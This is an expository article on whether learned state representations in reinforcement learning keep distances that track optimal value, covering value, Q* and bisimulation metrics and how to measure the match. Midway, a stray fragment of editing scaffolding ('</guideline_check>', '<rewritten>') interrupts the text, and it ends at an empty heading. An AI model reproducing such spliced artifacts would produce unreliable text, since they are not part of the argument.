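# Do Compressed Representations in Reinforcement Learning Preserve the Geometry of the Optimal Value Function?

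## What would it mean for a representation's distances to track value?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to act over many steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new observation. A state is a complete description of the environment's situation. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

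When observations are large, such as camera images or video game screens, the agent usually uses a neural network to compress each one into a short vector, a list of numbers, before it chooses an action. The distance between two situations is then the distance between their vectors. Some situations are better than others, in that more reward can follow from them. One can test whether the distances match the differences in how good the situations are, but only after defining "good" and "match".

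### A corridor with five cells

Take five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with the goal in cell 3. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps give a reward of 0.

Most agents count a late reward for less than an early one. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, does this: each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ. As the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, discounting keeps the total finite over an endless run and generally pushes the agent to reach its goals sooner. The optimal value of a state, written V\*, is the expected discounted reward under best play from that state. Q\* is the same quantity after a given first action. The two fit together like this:

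$$V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]$$

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and 𝔼 averages over the possible next states.

In the corridor, a single step from cell 2 or cell 4 collects the reward of 1, so V\* = 1. From cell 1 or cell 5, the first step gives no reward and leads to a cell with value 1, so with γ = 0.9, V\* = 0.9. The goal itself has V\* = 0 because the episode ends there, and the reward for reaching it counts towards the value of the cell the agent came from.

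Two states can have the same V\* but different Q\* values. In cell 2, stepping right is worth 1 and stepping left is worth 0.81, because it leads to a cell worth 0.9 and that value is discounted by one step. In cell 4 those numbers are swapped. Both cells therefore have a V\* of 1, but the best action is right in cell 2 and left in cell 4.

These values, and the differences between them, depend on the reward and discount that the designer chose, not just on the layout of the corridor. *Reinforcement Learning* works through a similar corridor, with the goal at one end, at several discounts. At γ = 1 every action in every cell is worth 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually; at γ = 0 only the step into the goal is worth anything. Here too, the four cells outside the goal would be equally good with γ = 1, and the outer cells would be worth nothing with γ = 0.

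### Inside the agent

A table can list five cells but not every possible image, so deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to approximate the policy or the values. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an observation into a vector, called the representation or latent vector. The layers after the encoder, called heads, output actions or values. Many agents have an actor, which outputs the policy, and a critic, which estimates a value function, and the two often share one encoder.

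Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast two ways of training such a network. In end-to-end training, the encoder and heads learn together on the reinforcement learning loss, and the representation is a by-product. The second way gives the encoder its own objective. They support it by arguing that end-to-end methods need more and more data as environments grow complex, and generalise badly even after small changes to the environment.

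A bottleneck limits what the representation can carry. A designer can impose one by keeping the vector short, adding noise to it, or allowing only a finite set of codes. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (Todorov and Sabatelli, 2026) uses a simple one. The encoder outputs a vector of, say, 256 numbers, a fixed projection reduces it to perhaps 4, and the policy and value heads receive only those 4.

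### Two codes for the same corridor

Suppose the bottleneck leaves two numbers per cell. Here are two of the many codes an encoder might produce.

| Cell | V\* | Value code | Position code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | (0.9, −0.01) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | (1, −0.01) | (2, 0) |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 4 | 1 | (1, 0.01) | (4, 0) |
| 5 | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.01) | (5, 0) |

In the value code, cells 1 and 5 are 0.02 apart, cells 1 and 2 are 0.1 apart, and cell 2 is about 1 away from the goal. These distances follow the differences in V\* almost exactly. In the position code, cells 1 and 5 are 4 apart, the largest distance in the corridor, although they are equally good. Cell 2 and the goal are only 1 apart, the smallest distance, although no two cells differ more in value.

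The agent needs the tiny second number in the value code because it marks which side of the goal the agent is on. If cells 2 and 4 had the same vector, the actor would receive the same input and have to behave the same way in both. A policy that always steps right, for example, never reaches the goal from cell 4.

### The claim

Write φ(s) for the representation of state s. The latent distance between two states is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their representations, and the value distance is the gap between their optimal values:

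$$d_{\text{latent}}(s,t)=\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(t)\rVert_2,\qquad d_{\text{value}}(s,t)=\lvert V^*(s)-V^*(t)\rvert$$

The claim under test is that the farther apart two states are in the latent space, the more their values tend to differ. We call the degree to which this holds the distance-value match. It can be scored in several ways, such as by the correlation between latent distance and value distance over pairs of states.

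For distances to track value, states with close codes must have similar values, and the converse must also hold. The first condition is much easier to meet. According to Echchahed and Castro, one mark of a good representation is that points close together in latent space produce similar value predictions, even when the original observations are far apart. A smooth value head ensures this, because if its output changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, states with close codes must get similar values. But states with similar values need not have close codes. As Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, the head maps a vector to a single number, so two states can be far apart in the vector space and still get the same value. For example, the position code meets the smoothness condition with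 L = 1 but places the two outer cells as far apart as the corridor allows.

Wang and colleagues compute value distances from the agent's own learned values. Testing whether a representation preserves the geometry of the optimal value function requires a reference critic instead, either the exact V\* or a near-optimal estimate of it obtained independently of the agent under test. Otherwise, an agent with a badly mistaken critic could score a perfect match because its representation would be compared with that critic's errors.

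A representation can also match V\* too closely. If latent distances were exactly proportional to differences in V\*, all the codes would lie on one straight line, ordered by value, and would encode nothing else. Cells 2 and 4 would have the same code. A usable representation therefore matches V\* only approximately, as the value code does, or matches a richer distance. One such distance is the largest difference in Q\* across actions, which puts cells 2 and 4 at 0.19 instead of 0. Behavioural metrics, which compare states by their rewards and by what happens next, are another option.

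### Computable value and good performance

Being able to compute value from a representation does not show that its distances track value. The position code is a counterexample. If x is its first number, V\* is 0.9 raised to the power |x − 3| − 1 everywhere except at the goal. A small head could learn that function, but distances in the code do not track value.

Researchers usually check for such information with a probe, a small model that they train to predict some quantity from a frozen representation. Even a perfect linear probe doesn't show that distances track value. If V\* is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, then only differences along the direction of the weights change the value. Latent distance combines differences in every direction, and with dozens or hundreds of dimensions, the differences that don't affect value can easily dominate it.

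*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) measured a gap of this kind for position instead of value. It used TwoRoom, a small two-dimensional environment in which a wall with a door separates two rooms. The encoder, part of a model that learns to predict what happens next, turned each image into 192 numbers. A linear probe recovered position from these numbers on held-out images with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Yet over 7,140 pairs of positions, latent distance correlated with true distance at only 0.43, and past about 120 units of true distance, latent distance fell slightly as true distance grew. This is one toy environment with a single training run per model, and the experiment did not test V\* directly. But the distinction between recovering a quantity with a probe and having distances track it also applies to value, so a high probe score for value would not by itself show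 that latent distances track value.

Kim (2026) similarly argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state can support accurate predictions without organising situations by value, reachability or the consequences of actions.

Good performance also doesn't show that a representation's distances track value. An agent with the position code can play the corridor perfectly by stepping right when x is below 3 and left when x is above it. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, found an example in trained networks, using a maze with six left-or-right choices on the way to the goal. They trained one network with DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values and acts on the highest, and another with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and uses a critic as an aid. The networks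 had identical layers up to their heads, and both learned to solve the maze.

Their representations still differed. DQN gave similar vectors to states that are equivalent after relabeling the actions, and in this maze those groupings match the structure of the value function. In the corridor, cells 2 and 4 are equivalent in this way if left and right are swapped. PPO gave similar vectors to states that share a best action, which in the corridor would group cell 1 with cell 2 and cell 4 with cell 5. Halvagal and colleagues compared the angles between vectors, and did so for groups of states, so they did not measure the distance-value match. But their result does show that we cannot infer the geometry of a representation from the agent's score.

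The same caution applies to results about bottlenecks. Todorov and Sabatelli tested their bottleneck on tasks ranging from simple control problems to Atari games and simulated robots. Agents typically recovered their usual performance once the number of dimensions passed a small threshold that varied with the task. This is good evidence that a few dimensions can be enough for choosing actions, but it doesn't show which situations the representation places close together.

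### Why anyone would want the match

If the match held, someone studying an agent could take one situation, look up the situations with the nearest codes, and see which ones are equally good under optimal play, without working out how the network computes anything. This would also show which situations the agent treats as equally good, but only to the extent that the agent's own values are close to V\*. In the value code, the nearest neighbour of cell 1 is cell 5, at the opposite end of the corridor, so a person who had never seen the reward could learn that cell 5 is the closest to cell 1 in value.

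People have been trying to understand agents this way for a decade. *Graying the Black Box* (2016) grouped the states a DQN agent encountered, partly using hand-crafted features, and used the groups to interpret the agent's learned policy. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) criticizes such early studies for requiring a lot of manual work and relying on t-SNE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional vectors that gives unstable results. Knowing in advance what closeness in the representation means would remove at least some of the guesswork.

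text's absence of any, so none needed fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
In the most attractive example, from *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on 5 million chess positions that the engine Stockfish had labelled with win probabilities. Training pulled two positions together if their win probabilities differed by less than 0.05 and pushed them apart otherwise. In a two-dimensional picture of the representation, decisive games trace smooth paths towards the winner's side, while close games stay near the centre. In *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), the same researchers chose moves by how far the resulting positions lay along a single direction from lost to won. But the encoder has this geometry because the training objective imposed it, using a strong engine's evaluations,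 and a two-dimensional picture is weak evidence about distances in a thousand-dimensional space.

Representations whose distances track value may also transfer less well to new goals. Wang and colleagues froze encoders from DQN agents trained to reach one goal in a small maze, then trained new value heads to reach other goals. Among networks with ReLU activations, representations that kept states of similar value apart tended to transfer better, and performance dropped for those specialised to the original value function.

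The corridor shows how that could happen. If the goal moves from cell 3 to cell 5, the optimal values of cells 1 to 4 become 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The old value code still places cells 2 and 4 at almost the same point, though cell 4 is now clearly better. The unchanged position code, which failed the test with the goal in the middle, now tracks value almost perfectly over those four cells.

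## Which distance between states should the representation match?

The gap in V\* is the most direct thing to compare latent distances with, but researchers have proposed several other distances between states, all built from rewards and their consequences. Even in the five-cell corridor, which cells count as close depends on the distance used.

### Differences in value

A critic can estimate V\* or Q\*, and each gives its own distance. For V\* it is the value distance defined earlier. For Q\*, Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, take the largest difference over actions:

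$$d_{Q^*}(s,t)=\max_a\lvert Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(t,a)\rvert$$

The Q\* distance is never smaller than the value distance, because V\* is the maximum of the Q\* values, and the maximum of a list can't change by more than the largest change in any entry. But it can be larger. For cells 2 and 4, on either side of the goal, the value distance is 0 and the Q\* distance is 0.19, so an encoder that matched the Q\* distance would represent them differently.

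The Q\* distance also retains information that a good agent never uses. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes a grid world where each state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. The best action and its value don't depend on colour. But Q\* assigns a value to every action, including bad ones such as changing the colour, so two states that differ only in colour have different Q\* values.

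In 2006 the same three researchers sorted state abstractions, which are rules for merging states, into five types. The types range from strictest to loosest in what the merged states must have in common.

| Merged states share | Planning on the merged states | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q-values under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
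| Q\* for every action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but acting on the learned values is optimal |
| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

V\* alone is not on the list, and merging states by V\* alone would put cells 2 and 4 together.

An abstraction either merges two states or keeps them separate, so it doesn't show when separate states are almost equivalent. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) relaxes the first and third types so that merged states need to agree only approximately. A distance assigns every pair of states a number for how much they differ. The bisimulation metric is the distance for the first type, and the Q\* distance is the one for the third.

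### The bisimulation metric

Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first published in 2004, argue that this is too strict to be useful. In their four-state example, a slight difference in one transition probability stops two states from being bisimilar, even when all that depends on it is a tiny reward. They therefore measure how far two states are from being bisimilar. In the form most common today, the distance is

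$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big[\lvert R(s,a)-R(t,a)\rvert+\gamma\,W_1(d)\big(P(s,a),P(t,a)\big)\Big]$$

where P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states after action a in state s.

The term W₁(d) is the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues explain as a shipping problem. The first distribution gives the supply of probability at each state, and the second gives the demand. Shipping one unit from state x to state y costs d(x, y), and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of turning the first distribution into the second. For example, suppose an action leads from s to cell 1 or cell 2 with equal probability, and from t always to cell 2. Half the probability is already in cell 2 and the other half has to move there from cell 1, so the distance is half of d(1, 2).

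Because d appears on both sides of the definition, we can compute it by starting with d = 0 for every pair and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ, so the process converges to a unique answer, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) sets out. For cells 2 and 4, the first pass gives a distance of 1, because stepping right earns 1 from cell 2 and 0 from cell 4. Those steps lead to the goal and cell 5, and by the third pass the difference between these two states has added 0.9 × 0.9, and the distance settles at 1.81.

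Papers weight the reward and next-state terms differently. Ferns and colleagues suggest multiplying the reward term by 1 − γ, which keeps all distances between 0 and 1 if the rewards lie in that range. With γ = 0.9, this makes every distance a tenth of its unscaled size. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that several definitions are in use, and *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) leaves both weights as free coefficients. The distances below use a weight of 1 on rewards and γ on next states. Rescaling the whole metric doesn't affect a correlation, but changing only the next-state weight changes which pairs are relatively close.

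### Why the metric limits differences in value

Ferns and colleagues proved that two states can't differ in V\* by more than their bisimulation distance. A short argument, close to one that Taylor, Precup and Panangaden give in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, goes by induction. Start with V₀ = 0 everywhere and compute

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P(s,a)}V_n\big]$$

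These functions converge to V\*. Suppose that |Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of states, which is certainly true for V₀. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\lvert V_{n+1}(s)-V_{n+1}(t)\rvert&\le\max_a\Big[\lvert R(s,a)-R(t,a)\rvert+\gamma\,\big\lvert\mathbb{E}_{P(s,a)}V_n-\mathbb{E}_{P(t,a)}V_n\big\rvert\Big]\\&\le\max_a\Big[\lvert R(s,a)-R(t,a)\rvert+\gamma\,W_1(d)\big(P(s,a),P(t,a)\big)\Big]=d(s,t)\end{aligned}$$

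The first line follows from the fact about maxima above. The second follows from the shipping picture. Moving a unit of probability from x to y changes the average of Vₙ by at most d(x, y), so the whole plan changes it by at most the sum of each amount moved times the distance it moves. Letting n go to infinity gives |V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

Applying the same step to each action separately, with V\* in place of Vₙ, shows that the metric also bounds the Q\* distance, as Le Lan and colleagues state. So for any two states, the value distance is at most the Q\* distance, which is at most the bisimulation distance. For cells 2 and 4, these distances are 0, 0.19 and 1.81.

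### Equal values can be far apart

The bound implies that states close in the bisimulation metric have similar values, but states with similar values can still be far apart in the metric.

Take an environment with one action and γ = 0.9. State A pays 1 and then nothing. State B pays 0, and on the next step 10/9, and then nothing. The later reward is worth 0.9 × 10/9 = 1 today, so both states have a value of 1. Their bisimulation distance is

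$$d(A,B)=\lvert 1-0\rvert+0.9\times\tfrac{10}{9}=2$$

With one action and no randomness, the value distance is the absolute value of the summed discounted reward differences, so an early loss can cancel a later gain. The bisimulation metric prevents this by taking the absolute value of each difference before summing. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) extend this to random processes with no choice of action in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*. They show that the metric is the smallest expected sum of discounted absolute reward differences over all ways of running the two processes side by side, provided neither depends on the other's future. The metric therefore measures differences in reward at each time step, while V\* depends only on the expected discounted total.

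The corridor has the same problem. Cells 1 and 2 differ in value by only 0.1, but their bisimulation distance is 1.9. Stepping right from cell 2 earns the reward and ends the episode, while stepping right from cell 1 earns nothing and leads to a cell one step from the reward. The metric counts both differences in full. The bisimulation distance between cell 2 and the goal is only 1, although no two cells differ more in value. Over all ten pairs of cells, the correlation between bisimulation distance and value distance is −0.96.

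The bound holds for every pair in the corridor, yet the two distances rank the pairs in nearly opposite orders. A match to the bisimulation metric therefore can't be treated as evidence of a match to V\*, although the corridor is an extreme case, a tiny environment with a single reward.

### Following one policy

The bisimulation metric takes the worst case over all actions, including those that no sensible agent would choose. In 2020 Pablo Samuel Castro introduced a version that follows a single policy π:

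$$d^\pi(s,t)=\lvert R^\pi(s)-R^\pi(t)\rvert+\gamma\,W_1(d^\pi)\big(P^\pi(s),P^\pi(t)\big)$$

R^π(s) is the average reward the policy earns in state s, and P^π(s) is the distribution of the next state. This distance bounds differences in V^π, the expected discounted reward under π.

The original metric gives no such guarantee for an arbitrary policy, as Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) point out in *MICo*. Two states with identical rewards and transitions have a bisimulation distance of 0, but their values differ under a policy that picks a rewarding action in one and an unrewarding action in the other.

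If π is optimal, V^π equals V\*, so the bound applies to the value distance. But methods that train encoders on this metric generally use the agent's current policy, so the target reflects that policy's mistakes and changes whenever the policy does.

Computing the Wasserstein term exactly is expensive, and estimates of it from sampled transitions are generally biased. Castro and colleagues avoid it with the MICo distance, short for "matching under independent couplings":

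$$U^\pi(s,t)=\lvert R^\pi(s)-R^\pi(t)\rvert+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\pi(s),\;t'\sim P^\pi(t)}\big[U^\pi(s',t')\big]$$

MICo draws one next state from each distribution independently and averages the distances between them, instead of finding the pairing that minimizes the average distance. The computation time for an exact calculation then grows with the fourth power of the number of states instead of roughly the fifth, and an agent can estimate the distance from pairs of transitions it has already observed. The MICo distance between two states is still an upper bound on the difference in their values under V^π.

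The drawback is that the MICo distance from a state to itself can be positive, because two independently sampled transitions from the same state can lead to different states. Castro and colleagues give an example with two states, x and y. State x gives a reward of 1, then either stays put or moves to y with equal probability. From y, the reward is always 0. With γ = 0.9, x has a value of about 1.82 and y has a value of 0. The MICo distance between them is also 1.82, but the distance from x to itself is 1.06.

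The ordinary distance between a vector and itself is zero, so for training encoders the researchers subtract half of each state's self-distance from the MICo distance. This leaves x and y 1.29 apart, less than the difference in their values, so the corrected distance is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the value gap. In randomly generated environments, it still exceeded the gap on average, and by less than either the uncorrected MICo distance or the policy-dependent bisimulation metric did. But many pairs of states could still have violated the bound, and the tests used random policies instead of optimal ones.

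*Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (Pavse, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in a related measure that compares state-action pairs. Independent draws can make a pair less similar to itself than to some other pair, and the value bound holds only with an added constant. Earlier methods removed the constant by assuming that transitions were deterministic or Gaussian.

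Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object to the policy-dependent definition itself, first because it averages rewards before comparing them. In their example, the policy in one state chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 1. In a second state it does the same, except that a different action has reward 1. The distance is 0 because the average rewards are equal, although the policy behaves differently in the two states. They propose drawing an action independently in each state and averaging the absolute differences in reward, which gives these states a distance of about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

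This only partly fixes the problem. If two actions are drawn independently from the first state's own policy, their rewards differ by ½ on average, the same as between the two states. The new term therefore reflects the spread of rewards within a state, which is not the same as a difference between policies. It also changes nothing when the policy is deterministic. Under an optimal policy in the corridor, cells 2 and 4 both give a reward of 1 and lead to the goal, so the distance between them is 0 under both definitions, even though the policy steps right in one and left in the other.

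The second complaint is that the weights on rewards and next states are fixed, although their relative importance may vary between tasks and during training. Zhang and colleagues let the weighting adapt, which may well help an agent learn but makes the target harder to interpret. If the weight on next states falls below γ, the metric undercounts later rewards and the value bound can fail.

### Treating mirrored states as equivalent

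Cells 2 and 4 are equivalent if one swaps left and right. The bisimulation metric still puts them 1.81 apart, because it compares stepping right in one with stepping right in the other.

An MDP homomorphism allows the swap. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of an environment as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, define a homomorphism as a map f from the states of one MDP to the states of a usually smaller one, together with a map g_s for each state s that translates its actions. The translation has to preserve rewards and the probabilities of moving between groups of merged states:

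$$R'\big(f(s),g_s(a)\big)=R(s,a),\qquad P'\big(f(s),g_s(a),f(s')\big)=\sum_{s'':\,f(s'')=f(s')}P(s,a,s'')$$

In the corridor, f can map cells 1 and 5 to one "outer" state and cells 2 and 4 to one "inner" state, which leaves three states instead of five. The action maps translate "right" in cells 1 and 2, and "left" in cells 4 and 5, to "towards the goal". State-action pairs that map to the same pair in the smaller MDP have the same optimal value, and translating an optimal policy for the smaller MDP back gives an optimal policy for the full corridor.

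But the merged state alone isn't enough to choose an action. The action maps specify whether "towards the goal" means left or right, so if a representation merged mirrored cells completely, the actor would need to get that information another way.

These cases are common in larger environments too. In the maze where Halvagal and colleagues compared DQN and PPO, a homomorphism merges 2.4% of all pairs of states. They report that 62% of those merged pairs share a best action. In the other 38%, the two states are equally good but have different best actions.

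Exact symmetry, like exact bisimulation, is fragile, so Taylor and colleagues define a graded version, the lax bisimulation metric. It matches each action in one state to the action in the other with the most similar reward and consequences, then takes the distance between the worst-matched pair. The distance is 0 exactly when some homomorphism merges the two states. It still bounds the difference in V\*, and it is never larger than the ordinary bisimulation metric. Taylor and colleagues tested both metrics on a cross-shaped maze of 25 cells with a reward in the centre. As they loosened the tolerance for merging, the lax metric quickly reduced the maze to six or seven groups, close to the natural grouping by distance from the centre. The ordinary metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, even though these can behave quite differently.

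Ravindran and Barto instead average the rewards and transitions of states that are only roughly equivalent. They bound the resulting loss in value, but the bound is loose when the discount factor is high. At γ = 0.9 it multiplies any mismatch in reward by 20.

### What each choice keeps and discards

The table gives these distances for three pairs of cells in the corridor. Nothing in the corridor is random, so the MICo distance under an optimal policy equals the policy-dependent metric.

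| Distance | Cells 2 and 4 | Cells 1 and 2 | Cell 2 and goal | What can still differ at distance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | The best action; the timing of rewards |
| Q\* | 0.19 | 0.1 | 1 | The timing of rewards |
| Bisimulation | 1.81 | 1.9 | 1 | Only details that never affect reward |
| Policy-dependent, optimal policy | 0 | 1.9 | 1 | The action taken; the results of all other actions |
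| Lax bisimulation | 0 | 1.81 | 1 | The names of actions |

Le Lan and colleagues tested how well several of these distances group states by value. They generated 100 random environments with 200 states and 5 actions each, hid the optimal values of some states, and estimated each hidden value from the state's nearest neighbour under each distance. For V\*, the lax metric produced smaller errors than the Q\* distance, and both did better than the ordinary bisimulation metric. For Q\*, the Q\* distance did particularly well, while the lax metric failed to generalise because it ignores which action is which. They computed every distance from a full model of the environment, so the test doesn't measure how easily an agent could learn them. Random environments also lack the regular structure of a maze or a game.

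"Tracks an optimal critic" is therefore ambiguous unless the distance is specified. The word "critic" is ambiguous too, since PPO's critic estimates V and DQN learns Q. V\* is the natural target for finding equally good situations. Q\* is suitable if nearby codes should also call for similar actions, because two states at Q\* distance 0 always share their best actions. The bisimulation metric instead tests whether two situations produce the same rewards at the same times whatever the agent does. A representation can match either value or the bisimulation metric closely while matching the other badly.

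## How can the match be measured?

To measure the match, a researcher samples some states, computes the distance between representations and the gap in V\* for every pair, and checks how well the two lists agree. The same procedure works with the Q\* distance or a behavioural metric in place of the gap in V\*.

### The procedure

1. Sample states from the environment, leaving out those the encoder saw during training.
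2. Get the optimal value of each state from a reference critic.
3. Freeze the encoder, encode every state, and compute the latent distance and the value distance for every pair. A sample of 1,000 states gives 499,500 pairs.
4. Correlate the two lists of distances.
5. Repeat the calculation with controls, such as an untrained encoder, to rule out simpler explanations for the correlation.

The measured match depends on which states are sampled. Wang and colleagues took their 1,000 test transitions from episodes played by a random policy so that the sample covered the whole maze. A skilled agent would mostly visit high-value states, and a match among those might not hold elsewhere.

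Four states, A, B, C and D, are enough to show the calculation. Their optimal values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and an encoder gives them the codes (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 3) and (4, 0).

| Pair | Value distance | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 3.61 |
| A and D | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 1 | 3.16 |
| B and D | 3 | 3 |
| C and D | 2 | 3.61 |

Spearman correlation replaces each distance with its rank, giving tied distances their average rank, and then correlates the ranks. From top to bottom, the value distances have ranks 1.5, 3.5, 6, 1.5, 5 and 3.5, and the latent distances have ranks 1, 4.5, 6, 3, 2 and 4.5. The average rank in both lists is 3.5. Multiplying the paired deviations from that average and adding them up gives 10, and the squared deviations add up to 16.5 and 17, so

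$$\rho=\frac{10}{\sqrt{16.5\times 17}}\approx 0.60$$

Yet a linear probe recovers V\* exactly from these codes, because V\* is the first number in each. The second number, which is 3 for state C and unrelated to value, lowers the correlation. It puts C farther from B than D is, although B and C differ in value by 1 and B and D by 3. If the 3 were a 30, the probe would still recover V\* exactly, but the correlation would drop to 0.03.

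### Where a reference critic comes from

When an environment is small enough to list every state, dynamic programming gives the exact V\*. The usual method is value iteration, which repeats the same update used in the earlier proof that the bisimulation metric bounds differences in value. With γ = 0.99, 1,000 sweeps over the states reduce the error to less than 0.005% of its original size.

Wang and colleagues ran value iteration on the 173 cells of their maze, but used the results only to rank goals by how similar they were. With almost no extra work, they could have used the exact V\* to test their encoders, instead of the agent's own estimates.

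Solved games are another source of optimal values. A solver can give the outcome of any Connect Four position under perfect play, and chess tables give exact outcomes for every position with up to seven pieces. If the only outcomes are win, draw and loss, many distances between values will be tied. Discounting a win by the number of moves it takes spreads the values out, but it also changes what counts as a good position.

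Neither method is usually practical in simulated control. However, the simulator provides the true state, such as the angle and speed of every joint, so a researcher can train a separate agent on that state and use its critic to evaluate an encoder that receives only images. The critic estimates the value of that agent's policy, which approaches V\* only as the policy approaches the optimal one. The critic's accuracy also needs checking, which the researcher can do by running the agent from the sampled states and comparing the critic's predictions with the rewards the agent collects.

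That check is needed even when the agent scores well. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on Kinetix, a collection of generated physics tasks. They compared choosing training levels to suit the agent with drawing levels from a fixed distribution. Choosing levels to suit the agent led to higher returns, but the critic's predictions had a weaker rank correlation with the returns that followed. In the most complex tasks, that correlation fell substantially during training. A critic like that would be a poor reference, even though it belongs to the agent with higher returns.

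Training two reference critics independently gives a rough upper limit for an encoder's score. If the critics' value distances correlate at only 0.8, an encoder that scores 0.75 against one of them matches about as well as the test can detect. Neuroscientists use a similar limit, the noise ceiling, when they compare models with noisy brain recordings.

### Why the agent's own critic makes the test circular

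The agent's own critic is the easiest source of value estimates, but its value head computes them from the codes being tested. States with close codes therefore tend to get similar estimates, even before the agent has learned anything.

Suppose an untrained encoder gives each state two independent random numbers from the same normal distribution, and an untrained head sums them with random weights. Although neither has any information about reward, the Pearson correlation between latent distance and the gap in the head's output is about 0.69 over a large sample of state pairs. It is 0.48 with four numbers per state and 0.06 with 256. The correlation between latent distance and the gap in V\* would be about 0 however many numbers each state has.

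The inflation is worst for short codes, because a single direction accounts for much of the total distance. A researcher who compared bottlenecks of different widths using each agent's own critic could conclude that narrow ones organise states by value, even though the arithmetic alone would make their match look closer.

### What plots can show

Much of the early evidence about the geometry of trained agents came from t-SNE plots. For each point, t-SNE converts its distances to all other points into neighbour probabilities, using a scale that adapts to how crowded the area is. It then arranges the points in two dimensions so that their new neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible.

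"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" (2015) plots game states by their representation in the last hidden layer of a DQN agent playing Space Invaders, and colours each point by the agent's own value estimate. States with similar estimates were often close together even when the screens looked different. But high estimates also appeared in separate parts of the plot, for screens full of enemies and for screens that were nearly clear.

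*Graying the Black Box* took this further in 2016 with 120,000 game states. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor reduced the 512 numbers for each state to 50 with principal component analysis, applied t-SNE, and coloured the points by estimated Q-values and by features such as the player's position or the number of lives left. Examining the clusters by hand helped them describe how the agents played three Atari games and form hypotheses they could not have drawn from a single correlation. The plots didn't measure the distance-value match, since the colours came from the agent's own estimates and the distances on the page were not the latent distances. More recently, Todorov and Sabatelli also plotted how value varies across their low-dimensional codes in small environments.

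A guide in the online journal Distill warns that the size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot, and sometimes the distance between clusters, means nothing. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. For example, if two pairs of points are 1 and 10 apart, their squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 10,000 to both squared distances makes the distances about 100.005 and 100.5, which are almost equal. So the same neatly clustered plot can come from well-separated groups or from points that are all nearly the same distance apart.

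Conversely, Bergam and colleagues prove that two datasets whose distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage can produce completely different plots. Their proofs don't imply that every t-SNE plot is misleading, and earlier work showed that well-separated, round clusters do appear as clusters. But nobody can tell from a plot alone whether it is misleading.

Looking up neighbours in the original space avoids this problem. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) plotted its codes with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, but the plot didn't show which aspects of the observation the encoder had kept. The paper therefore added a second analysis, which picked 20 random states from a simulated reaching task and retrieved the five nearest codes for each from other trajectories. The neighbours generally had the same task state even when the backgrounds differed.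 The analysis used images instead of values, but with a reference critic one could just as easily compare the V\* of each state with that of its neighbours.

The distance in that analysis divides each number in the code by its spread, so that numbers on a large scale don't dominate. In the four-state example, this scaling would bring the correlation back to 0.60 after the change from 3 to 30. But it also changes the geometry being tested, so a researcher should choose the distance before seeing the results.

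### Correlating the distances

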